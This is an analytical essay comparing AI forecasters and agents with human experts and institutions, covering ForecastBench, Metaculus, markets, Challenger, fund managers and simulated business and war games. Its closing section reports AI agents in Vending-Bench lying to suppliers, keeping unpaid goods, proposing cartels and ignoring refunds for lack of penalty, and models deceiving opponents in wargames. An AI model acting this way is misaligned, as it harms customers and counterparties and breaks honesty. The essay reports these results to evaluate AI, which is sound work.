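Two years later, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from the start-up Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference like the observed one 41 per cent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14 to 16 per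 cent. These results are consistent with a tie but do not prove one, because such tests can miss a real difference. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, where fast access to data helps most, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's project and sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the baseline was a snapshot of individuals "working largely alone, with minimal updating". It pointed out that discussion and revision are essential to how superforecasters work.

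According to Karger and colleagues' account of the experiment, the superforecasters had nine days. Each began by answering 20 questions alone. Roughly halfway through, the organisers let them see one another's forecasts and reasons, discuss every question and answer extra ones. The score uses the median of about eight answers per question, so the human baseline is a group's combined forecast after several days of deliberation.

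Good Judgment has a stronger case on the other points. The superforecasters' answers were taken on a single date, although they would normally revise them as news arrived. The 39 forecasters were also spread over 200 questions for a few days and had not worked together for months as a team. Nobody knows how much better such a team would have done here. If it had improved on the baseline by the full 23 per cent from the earlier experiment, its Brier score would have been about 0.074, an improvement almost as large as the superforecasters' lead over the public. That estimate is probably too generous, since the baseline already includes some benefit from discussion.

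A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* made the opposite complaint, that the test compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats the crowd's individual members. This complaint is much weaker now because the leading systems also combine multiple forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs their reasoning.

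A more serious weakness is that today's AI systems never answered the questions the superforecasters answered in 2024. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for the fall of 2026, but does not seem to have published the results by early December. AI systems also have an advantage because they can enter repeatedly. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster observes that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass the human score by luck.

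### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids an old baseline by recruiting professionals for each contest. In spring 2026, ten forecasters with excellent records on the platform answered 99 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Metaculus compared them with the ten bots that had done best on other questions from the same tournament. It combined each group's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions and an average for numerical ones.

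| Season | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

After four seasons of no clear progress against the professionals, the bots nearly matched them. In spring the professionals still did better on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots had larger margins on many of the questions they won. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, though Metaculus warns that there were few questions of each type.

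*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team scored −0.26 in the following tournament. This score is not significantly different from zero or from the spring result.

These "teams" are statistical constructions, since their members did not have to agree on an answer. The professionals were closer to a real team because they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in a comment section. They had three days for each question, while the bots had an hour and a half and did not see the professionals' work.

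Compared individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring. They averaged about 22.6 points a question on a scale that compares each forecaster with all the others, while GreeneiBot2, the bot with the highest total, averaged 20.5. But the ranking is based on total points, so it penalises bots that skip questions. Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points, a higher average than six of the professionals, but it answered only 71 questions, and its true average could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 35. By summer, only four professionals outscored every bot.

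Metaculus found that pooling forecasts helped the bots. Against the professional team, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The professionals may have had less to gain from taking a median because they had already read one another's forecasts. Adding more bots eventually lowered the score, because weak forecasters began to outnumber strong ones. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Bots built on the same few models also share errors, which limits how much adding even good bots can help.

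Comparing the best bot with the typical professional on the 99 spring questions put humans ahead, while comparing the two medians on the same questions showed a near tie.

Part of the bots' improvement came from organising models better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses, reports that in the fall of 2025 the five best bots beat a simple bot built on a comparable model by 5 to 11 points per question. The best bots divided up the research, ran several forecasts and combined the results. Newer models improved scores by about 0.9 points a month, so better organisation was worth roughly nine months of model progress. Human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project made a roughly similar gain by working in teams.

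Developers can also test a bot on past questions, change its instructions and test it again, because it won't remember the first attempt. Human forecasters can't forget what happened, so they have to wait for new events to test a new method. Tests on past questions can mislead if the model learned the outcomes in training or finds them in a search. When researchers asked models to pretend not to know what had happened, their Brier scores differed by 52 per cent from those of models that didn't know. The same synthesis therefore treats claims of superforecaster-level accuracy as doubtful when they rest on past questions. The ForecastBench and Metaculus results don't have this problem, because the events hadn't happened when the forecasts were made.

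An AI also won the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, on 5 September, and other AIs came second and fifth. In the spring cup, humans had taken the first two places and a bot from the start-up Preseen had come third. Before the summer cup ended, Metaculus users put the chance of a bot winning at 15 per cent, as Scott Alexander reported on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

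The cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals, because its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and luck on a few questions can decide the ranking. A forecaster who works with Preseen and writes the newsletter Telling the Future called such placings "exhibition results" but still judged that AI had come close to matching skilled humans.

### Starting from the market's price

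On ForecastBench's market questions, both humans and AI systems could see a market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts, examines how many entries improved on the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. That comparison is harsh, because the price the forecasters had seen was ten days older. But three-quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price.

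Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the market. Each looks better than the market price when tested alone, but neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for all 527 tests. Dominus argues that this correction is too strict for these two, since other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters also used the market price, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

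Ordinary models owe much of their forecasting accuracy to the market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without the price, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 70.9. These models could not look up news, so the experiment understates what a system with a search engine can do without the price.

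Good Judgment describes a similar pattern in a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The AI system matched the market, but its written explanations cited market prices as a main source. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 meeting, when they put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties. The Fed did cut rates, but one correct forecast is little evidence that complete certainty was justified, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison.

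A market price already combines the judgement of many traders who lose money when they are wrong. An AI that starts its forecast from that price is working as a member of the institution, so a good score doesn't show that it could replace the market. If every trader copied the price, nobody would add new information to it.

Some AI systems trade against the market and profit. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. The Hindustan Times calls it the sixth-best return in the exchange's history. FutureSearch, another start-up, made 6 per cent in about three months on a portfolio of $100,000. The first result drew attention because it was extreme, and the second covers a short period.

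Beating a market in this way is also easier than matching it on every question. Traders can choose their questions, unlike forecasters in a tournament, so they can ignore thousands of sensible prices and bet on the few that look wrong. Alexander suggests that AI profits largely because it can search hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours to study one.

The other traders then adapt. When Alexander asked the developer whether he could repeat his return, the developer said no, because his AI had already taken the easy profits and rivals with similar systems were competing for the rest. In The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's other founder predicts that AI will soon dominate such markets. If it does, their prices would no longer be a human benchmark.

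### Whether people are near the limit

The Metaculus contest is the closest test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, although it also included questions about business, science and sport. The bots nearly tied with ten professionals, which is consistent with the prediction, but they had narrowed the gap by about 19 points in roughly a year. By November 2026, Astral Codex Ten rated AI as equal to or better than the best humans on conventional forecasting questions.

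The rise in the bots' score from −1.25 to −0.26 doesn't show whether human teams are near the limit of what anyone can predict. If they are, the score should stay close to zero over the next few seasons; if not, it should keep rising.

The argument that forecasting accuracy is near its limit comes from a 2010 study by Daniel Reeves and colleagues, which Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. Prediction markets' typical errors were only 3 per cent smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6 per cent smaller for film takings. If markets of motivated traders can barely beat such models, most of the remaining error may be chance.

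Alexander replies that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports data, skilled forecasting improved the Brier score by about 0.04 over a naive guess. On Metaculus, where he says most questions are about world affairs, the professionals improved it by 0.13, about three times what the sports result would suggest is possible.

Reeves and his colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They looked separately at American football games between good and bad teams, which are easier to predict, and found that markets still had only a small advantage. The typical error was 13.0 points for the best market and 13.5 for a model that used only home advantage and past wins and losses. This weakens the argument from evenly matched teams, but it doesn't explain why the professionals did so much better than naive guesses on Metaculus.

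Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent. To estimate how far, he uses a rough scale on which professional superforecasters score 35 and perfect foresight scores 100. If AI improved on the best humans by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, it would reach 56. A comparison with chess gives 85. If the market forecast for an event was 50 per cent and the event then happened, a score of 56 would correspond to a forecast of about 54 per cent, and 85 to about 62. Alexander admits that much of the arithmetic is guesswork. The chess comparison seems the weakest part, because both chess players can see everything that matters on the board, while even the most skilled forecaster can't know a decision that a minister hasn't yet made.

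The AI Futures Project argues that humans are unlikely to be exactly at the limit of forecasting accuracy, because evolution on the African savannah did not select for the best possible Brier score. It concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may be little room for improvement.

The Good Judgment Project's results support part of each position. Teams beat individuals, so lone forecasters were not near the limit of accuracy, and better organisation could still improve forecasts. But the superforecaster teams may have already achieved much of the possible improvement. If they did, a tie between AI and a good team would reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the abilities of either side.

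### What the contests leave out

In these contests, someone other than the forecaster writes the questions. In a government or a company, deciding what to ask can matter more than the answer. An accurate forecaster can't warn an agency that a friendly regime might fall if the agency never asks about it. Good Judgment takes its topics from decision-makers, and complains that some of ForecastBench's "market questions" concern matters such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The co-founder of Mantic, a British forecasting start-up, told The Straits Times that the most advanced models can also devise their own questions, but no contest described here tests how well they do it.

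Decision-makers also want to know what would happen if they acted differently. A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event if another occurs, such as the chance of a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A year later, the experts Alexander interviewed still thought AI was worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, though they had no up-to-date measurement.

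Even a good conditional forecast may not tell a government what effect a decision would have. A recession can lead voters to choose the Democrats and then continue after the election, so a crash may be more likely after a Democratic win even if the party's policies do nothing to cause it. The institute is testing whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation in Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, where researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

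Long-range forecasts are harder to test. The Metaculus Cup looks about four months ahead. Researchers could score people's forecasts over 25 years, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a similar test. The record on AI progress also suggests caution about forecasts on unfamiliar subjects. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year.

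Telling the Future argues that a person choosing what to do gets little help from a single probability and also needs to know the reasons and what would change them. AI's speed and low price could help. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch answers in about ten minutes for a few dollars, so an official could ask about twenty versions of a plan. But cheap advice is also easy to ignore. When two AI forecasters put the chance of a verified US-China treaty to slow AI at 1 and 2.2 per cent, Alexander, whose movement was campaigning for one, decided the question was probably outside their competence. He may be right, but he noticed that he had rejected their advice the first time it challenged his own views.

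Finally, nobody in these contests has much reason to defeat the forecasters. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and the ministers and company directors whose choices settled the questions had little reason to care about either group's forecasts. By contrast, an intelligence agency's forecast can change the event it is about. Suppose the agency puts the chance of an attack on a northern crossing at 60 per cent, the army moves troops there, and the enemy sees them and attacks in the south instead. The forecast would score badly, although it may have been right at the time and may have saved the crossing.

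An opponent could also corrupt what the forecasters read. Preseen's bot has read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. This thoroughness helps as long as nobody is writing documents to mislead the bot. An enemy who knew which sources the leading bots relied on could plant a false report there for all of them to read.

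## Whether institutions do better than the experts inside them

Forecasting contests test small teams for a few months, but the argument for comparing AI with institutions starts from a much larger claim, that humans owe their success in adversarial and unverifiable domains largely to institutions. That could be true in several ways. An institution might know more than its best member, because its people and files together hold answers that no one person has. It might make better decisions than its best member would alone. Or it might simply last longer, surviving its mistakes and continuing after its staff leave.

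Evidence that an institution has expert knowledge is not evidence that it decides well or that it will survive, and the same is true of evidence for either of the other two. A ministry may employ the only person who sees an attack coming and still ignore her. A company can make bad decisions for years and survive on income from an old patent, while a well-run company can fail because its main customer did.

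### Two chess games against a crowd

Chess helps to separate knowing from deciding, because computers can establish long after a game which moves were sound.

In 1996 Anatoly Karpov easily beat a crowd of internet users who voted on each move. Microsoft gave the crowd more help when it hosted a similar game in 1999 against Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player. Four players aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move and explained it, and a grandmaster wrote a commentary. Voters had 18 hours to argue on a forum and vote, and the crowd played the move with the most votes. More than 50,000 people took part.

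The crowd became more organised when Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, kept a record of every suggested line of play and every reply that refuted it. People stopped duplicating one another's work, and players much stronger than Krush began sending her their ideas. She found a tenth move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and voters followed her advice on every move from then until the fiftieth, sometimes against all three other advisers. When a group of Russian grandmasters recommended a nineteenth move, forum members found a flaw in their analysis.

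Kasparov said he had never put as much effort into a game, but he won it after 62 moves and four months. Computers later proved that the position was a draw after the crowd's fiftieth move and remained one until its fifty-fourth. On that move three of the four advisers recommended moves that would have kept the draw, but the voters followed the fourth, Krush, whose move lost. The crowd had enough knowledge to draw, but by then the voters mostly trusted one very good adviser. Kasparov revealed afterwards that he had been reading the forum where the crowd planned its moves.

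In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, drew an online chess game against a crowd. According to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*, five coaches advised the voters, who posted more than 30,000 forum comments in six weeks. The voters had 24 hours to choose each move, according to Popular Science's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. They cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 a move, so most of the 143,000 who signed up did not vote on a typical move. The game used rules that shuffle the pieces on the back row, which makes memorised openings much less useful.

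On the fifth move, 35 per cent voted for a move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the sound alternative won by only 700 votes. Voting saved the crowd from a mistake that a randomly chosen voter, playing alone, would have had about a one-in-three chance of making. Later the players became more organised, listing moves that would lose quickly and preparing replies to what Carlsen was likely to do. Carlsen thought he had been slightly better early on, but said "they didn't give me a single chance" after that.

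Both crowds played far better than their average member could have. Nobody knows whether they played better than their best member, because the strongest adviser never played the champion alone at the same slow pace. By 2025 a free program on a phone could beat any human, so the draw is less impressive if many voters consulted one. Still, Karpov won easily and Kasparov with difficulty, which suggests that advisers, a forum and a shared record improved the crowd's play.

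### Warnings that leaders never heard, or dismissed

Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, people inside the organisation also had the right answer. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a four-level review, and everyone followed the procedure. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready to fly, and NASA's project managers, the programme manager and an associate administrator then reviewed the launch in turn.

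The known problems with the seals in the booster joints should have stopped the Challenger launch. Each joint had two seals, but in December 1982 NASA listed them as a part without a backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a flight in 1985 damaged the second seal in a joint, NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, the manager of the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row. The officials at the top two levels of the review did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

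On the afternoon before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C) and recommended against flying below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation that night over the engineers' continued objections. A NASA manager, Judson Lovingood, had suggested alerting the programme manager. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, told the Commission that he had decided not to take the matter higher.

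The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials who approved the launch would have done so if they had known all the facts. That may be generous, because the Commission also found that NASA had earlier rejected its own engineers' judgement that the joint's design was unacceptable, and had played down the problem in briefings. The engineers were right, so *Challenger* is strong evidence against the claim that institutions decide better than the experts inside them. NASA survived the disaster and flew shuttles again from 1988, so its survival is little evidence of how good the launch decision was.

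The political scientist Richard Betts thought failures like this were unavoidable in intelligence work, and argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganising agencies cannot prevent them. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes Betts's view that the blame seldom lies with the people who collect information, occasionally with the analysts, and most often with the leaders who use their work. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it.

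Betts also thought that the usual remedies create new problems. A rule to trust considered analysis would have helped during the 1974 Cyprus crisis, when American decision makers gave it too little attention and the latest raw reports too much. The same rule would have done harm before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, when officials disregarded warning signs because finished assessments played down the chance of war.

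An adviser who is wrong once can also lose influence. In May 1973, Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did that October. When none came in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had challenged, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. Even a correct warning can look like a false alarm if the enemy changes his plans because of it, as in the example of the northern crossing.

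That last point is a reason for caution about Betts's evidence, because historians can study Pearl Harbor but may never learn of an attack that a good warning prevented. His claim that failures will happen, like Perrow's view that accidents are inevitable in some systems, does not establish how often they happen. Betts's cases do not favour individual experts either. If leaders are the weak point, replacing an agency with its best analyst would leave the same leaders free to ignore her. His argument is compatible with agencies knowing more than any one analyst, though the tournament in which volunteers' combined forecasts beat those of intelligence analysts casts some doubt on that.

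### Fund managers against the market

Investment funds are a cleaner test than spy agencies because their results are public. Most are small institutions, with analysts, risk limits and people who can veto a trade. Their usual benchmark is an index, which tracks the value of a broad set of shares without anyone judging which are worth buying. Ganti (2026), in *Measuring the Managers*, reports that most US large-company funds beat the S&P 500 index in only three of the past 25 years, and the results are worse when measured over longer periods.

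Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* summarises the 20-year figures from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the index. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares "active" funds, whose managers choose investments, with the average "passive" fund, which copies an index, so the results on both sides are after fees. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) gives the latest short-run result.

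| Funds | Benchmark | Period | Trailed it or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share funds (Swedroe) | S&P Composite 1500 | 20 years to 2025 | 95% |
| Active funds of all kinds (Morningstar) | Passive funds | 10 years to June 2026 | 75% |
| US large-company funds (Morningstar) | Passive funds | 10 years to June 2026 | 87% |
| US large, fast-growing companies (Morningstar) | Passive funds | 20 years to June 2026 | over 99% |
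| US large-company funds (Ganti and colleagues) | S&P 500 | First half of 2026 | 67% |

S&P earns money when people invest in its indexes, but Morningstar finds much the same pattern with its own method. Managers do better in some markets, such as bonds, where 45 per cent of active funds beat their passive rivals over ten years.

Fees explain only part of this. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that 67 per cent of institutional accounts invested in large companies trailed the S&P 500 before fees in 2025, compared with 79 per cent of ordinary funds after fees. Top performance also rarely lasts. ETF Trends reports that only 0.46 per cent of the US share funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there in each of the next four years. That is close to the 0.39 per cent (0.25⁴) expected if rankings were random each year.

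Fund managers can be skilled and still produce these results. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs the average dollar must earn the market return. If the market returns 10 per cent and a fund returns 12, other investors must have earned less than 10. When a fund's analysts discover that a company is worth more than its price, they buy, and the price rises. An index investor who already holds the shares gains from that work without paying for it. Managers whose ideas are bad lose money and customers, and many of their funds close. The index fund therefore benefits from all the managers' judgement without depending on any one of them, which makes the competing managers together harder to beat than any single firm among them.

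The field also gets harder to beat as its members improve. Professionals had come to dominate trading by 1975, when the investment consultant Charles Ellis wrote that managers were not beating the market and that "the market is beating them" (quoted in Ganti). A manager today could be more skilled than one in 1960 and still have a worse record, because the people they trade against are more skilled too.

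The evidence from funds is mixed on whether institutions do better than experts. A market of competing firms prices shares better than nearly any expert or firm in it, but the ordinary firm, with its committees and analysts, has no visible advantage over a simple rule. Beating most funds is therefore an easier test for an AI than beating the market. Even beating the market would show only relative success, since shares can be badly mispriced in a bubble while most funds still trail the market.

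### Institutions that did not last

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by its surviving members. Anyone looking for resilient institutions will find old universities, central banks and armies, but not the ones that collapsed.

Studying only the funds that survive can overstate how often funds beat the index. Ganti explains that S&P avoids this by dividing by the number of funds that existed at the start of a period and counting those that closed or merged as failures. Suppose that, of 100 funds, 50 closed within 20 years and five of the survivors beat the index. Someone who studied only the funds still open would find that ten per cent had won, twice the true rate. In one large category of US funds, most of those that failed over 20 years had closed or merged.

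*The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009 and found a half-life of about ten years, whatever the industry. The typical listed company therefore disappears from the stock market well before a new graduate on its staff would retire. At that rate, about one company in a thousand would last a century, so about two dozen of 25,000 would do so even if none were better at surviving than the others.

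Daepp and colleagues also found that the death rate did not depend on a company's age. If experience made companies safer, older ones should die less often. The same should happen if some companies were sturdier than others, because the weak ones would die first. Perhaps age brings rigidity that cancels out what companies learn, or what they learn stops being useful as their rivals change. Many of these deaths were not failures, however, because a takeover also removes a company from the stock market, and its owners may have sold at a good price.

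States last longer, but many have died too. In *State Death*, Fazal points out that half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. Historians' records can omit such deaths. In *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, Griffiths and Butcher (2013) criticize the standard list of states for requiring diplomatic relations with Britain and France, which left out entire regional systems. Their criteria added 100 cases. If many of the missing states fell to colonial empires, the standard list made states look more durable than they were.

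### The case that institutions exist to avoid ruin

A defender of institutions can accept most of this and reply that accuracy is the wrong measure. In a footnote, Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Worried colleagues told him every year that war was coming, and he always denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in 46 years out of 48, or 96 per cent of the time, but following his advice would have been disastrous.

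Suppose a year of precautions costs 1 unit and being unprepared for a world war costs 100. Preparing every year would have cost 48 units, and following the researcher's advice would have cost 200. Constant preparation would have been the better policy if it prevented at least a quarter of the damage, even though it would have looked wasteful in 46 of the 48 years and a forecasting tournament would have rewarded the researcher.

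Reserves, vetoes and backup systems make sense on this view even when they don't improve anyone's judgement. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches in the 2025 chess game against Carlsen, said that his team asked itself, "How will he win if we don't collapse?" The team didn't need to beat Carlsen and never came close to doing so. He likewise described its play as sound but not especially enterprising.

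Avoiding ruin can matter more to the members of one institution than to someone looking at many. Suppose 100 bold companies each grow by 10 per cent a year but have a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, while 100 cautious ones grow by 4 per cent with a 0.5 per cent chance of collapsing. After fifty years, about 8 of the bold companies and 78 of the cautious ones would remain. Each bold survivor would be 117 times its original size, and each cautious one 7 times. A writer who studied only the biggest companies would recommend boldness because he would miss the 92 bold companies that collapsed. An investor who owned a share of all the companies might also prefer boldness, since the bold group would be worth more in total. Employees who have only one job, or citizens who have only one country, have much better reasons to be cautious.

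This is the best defence of the premise, and it fits how New Zealand prepared for earthquakes better than how anyone forecasts them. It also implies that an organisation built to avoid ruin should refuse most readily when refusing would do little harm and going ahead could be fatal, which doesn't always hold. NASA launched Challenger even though waiting for warmer weather would have done little harm compared with losing a shuttle and seven lives. The defence can also become an excuse, because no evidence could count against institutions if every poor forecast is treated as prudence and every surviving institution as proof of good design.

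### Wealth, slack and weak opponents

The most serious objection is that institutions often survive because they are rich, have room for error or face weak opponents. For example, Fazal (2004) finds in *State Death in the International System* that a state's survival depends largely on political geography and norms about conquest, and argues that states caught between two rivals are especially likely to disappear. A country in that position with excellent courts and ministries could lose its independence, while a worse-run country protected by an ocean kept its own. State deaths have also become rare since 1945, more plausibly because conquest became less acceptable than because governments everywhere became much better organised at once.

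Fund managers may have done better in the past because their opponents were weaker. Swedroe reports that about 20 per cent of funds once showed statistically significant skill before tax, and that fewer than 2 per cent do now. One of his explanations is that there are fewer investors who know less than the managers and whom they can profit from. On this account, the funds' results declined because their opponents got better, without their organisations getting worse. The earlier advantage may never have been large. Ganti notes that in 1933, when amateurs still did much of the trading, Alfred Cowles found that even the best forecasters' records were probably luck.

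Size also seems to help. Among the US large-company funds that Ganti examined, the average return in 2025 was 14.3 per cent when funds were weighted equally and 19.7 per cent when they were weighted by size. She suggests that economies of scale or better information may explain the gap. But successful funds also attract money, so some of the big funds may be big because they were already good.

Defenders can answer that institutions create slack. Rules, and people with the power to enforce them, keep money idle and aircraft miles apart. Without them, a bank's traders would lend out its reserves and an airport's managers would fit in more flights. Institutions also help create wealth, since people invest more where courts enforce contracts. Wealth alone is also not enough to protect a state, because small forces have sometimes conquered much richer ones.

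The disagreement matters for AI because money is easier to transfer than organisation. If a bank survives its mistakes mainly because of its capital, then an AI-run bank with the same capital would survive the same mistakes from its first day. If it survives because its staff catch errors early and can stop one another, the AI-run bank would also have to reproduce those checks. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing equally rich institutions that differ in organisation and face the same opponents. The Good Judgment Project could make a similar comparison by randomly assigning volunteers to teams, but researchers can't randomly assign constitutions to countries. The historical record therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument uses, namely that institutions have often helped people survive opponents and their own mistakes. How much of that success came from organisation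 has not been measured.

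## AI agents facing rivals, alone and in organised groups

Researchers can run the same AI model alone, under a supervisor and in a team, and compare the results, whereas nobody can rerun a country's history under a different constitution. In these experiments the models work as agents, meaning they take many actions in sequence, such as emailing suppliers and setting prices, with little human direction. They also face rivals who bargain, lie and respond to their actions, which rarely happens in a forecasting contest.

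### Board games and wargames

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, so anyone can break a promise. In 2022 researchers at Meta published results for Cicero, which combined a language model with a program for planning moves. In 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

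This was early evidence that a machine could bargain successfully with people who wanted to beat it. But its opponents each played alone, and because the league was anonymous, a player whom Cicero had betrayed couldn't warn the players in its next game. A foreign ministry keeps records of who has broken promises, so it should be harder to betray twice.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked language models to decide for similar teams. The models' choices broadly matched the experts', but could be more aggressive. When a model first had to write out the team's discussion, the imaginary team members agreed with one another far too readily. Describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the outcome.

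A human team is useful partly because its members disagree, and these models did not reproduce that disagreement. The study couldn't establish whether the humans or the models chose better, because nobody knows which choices would have ended a real crisis well.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash tried to deceive their opponents and reasoned about what they believed. None ever chose to give way or withdraw, even under severe pressure. The games included no human teams, so they don't show how an institution would have done. A lone human adviser can be just as ready to escalate. In 1979, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but he was waiting for confirmation from a warning system, which the simulated leaders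 did not have.

### A simulated market without courts

Business performance is easier to score than generalship because it can be measured by a bank balance. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat it, reliable ones can go bankrupt, and customers demand refunds. The agent pays $2 a day for its location and fails if it can't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. It is told that only the final bank balance counts. In the arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade and make agreements, but each is scored separately.

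In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record in the solo version of the vending test, with an average final balance of $11,182, although TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes this result to the competitive version. In the competitive version, TechRepublic reports, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, while OpenAI's model broke two and Kimi, a Chinese model, broke one. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds across six games, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won.

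Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed similar arrangements. The agents could email simulated management about problems. Every email got the same automatic reply, that management might or might not act on the report, and management never acted on any of them.

The simulation also left out the courts, regulators and lasting reputations that restrain real firms. If refusing a refund saves a firm $5 but carries a 2 per cent chance of a $500 fine, the expected fine is $10, so even a purely selfish firm should pay the refund. The simulation had no fines, and in one game Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by ignoring refund emails because there was no clear penalty.

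The broken truces are harder to interpret because a truce between sellers is often an agreement to stop undercutting each other. A real court would punish a firm for making such an agreement, not for breaking it, and customers benefit when the agreement collapses. The lies to suppliers are clearer evidence of misconduct, and they continued in newer models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these results.

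| Model | Average balance, solo version | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

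In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused to offer. The new supplier matched the $1.00 price. Models also misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. The most successful model in the table never lied, so dishonesty was evidently not necessary for profit.

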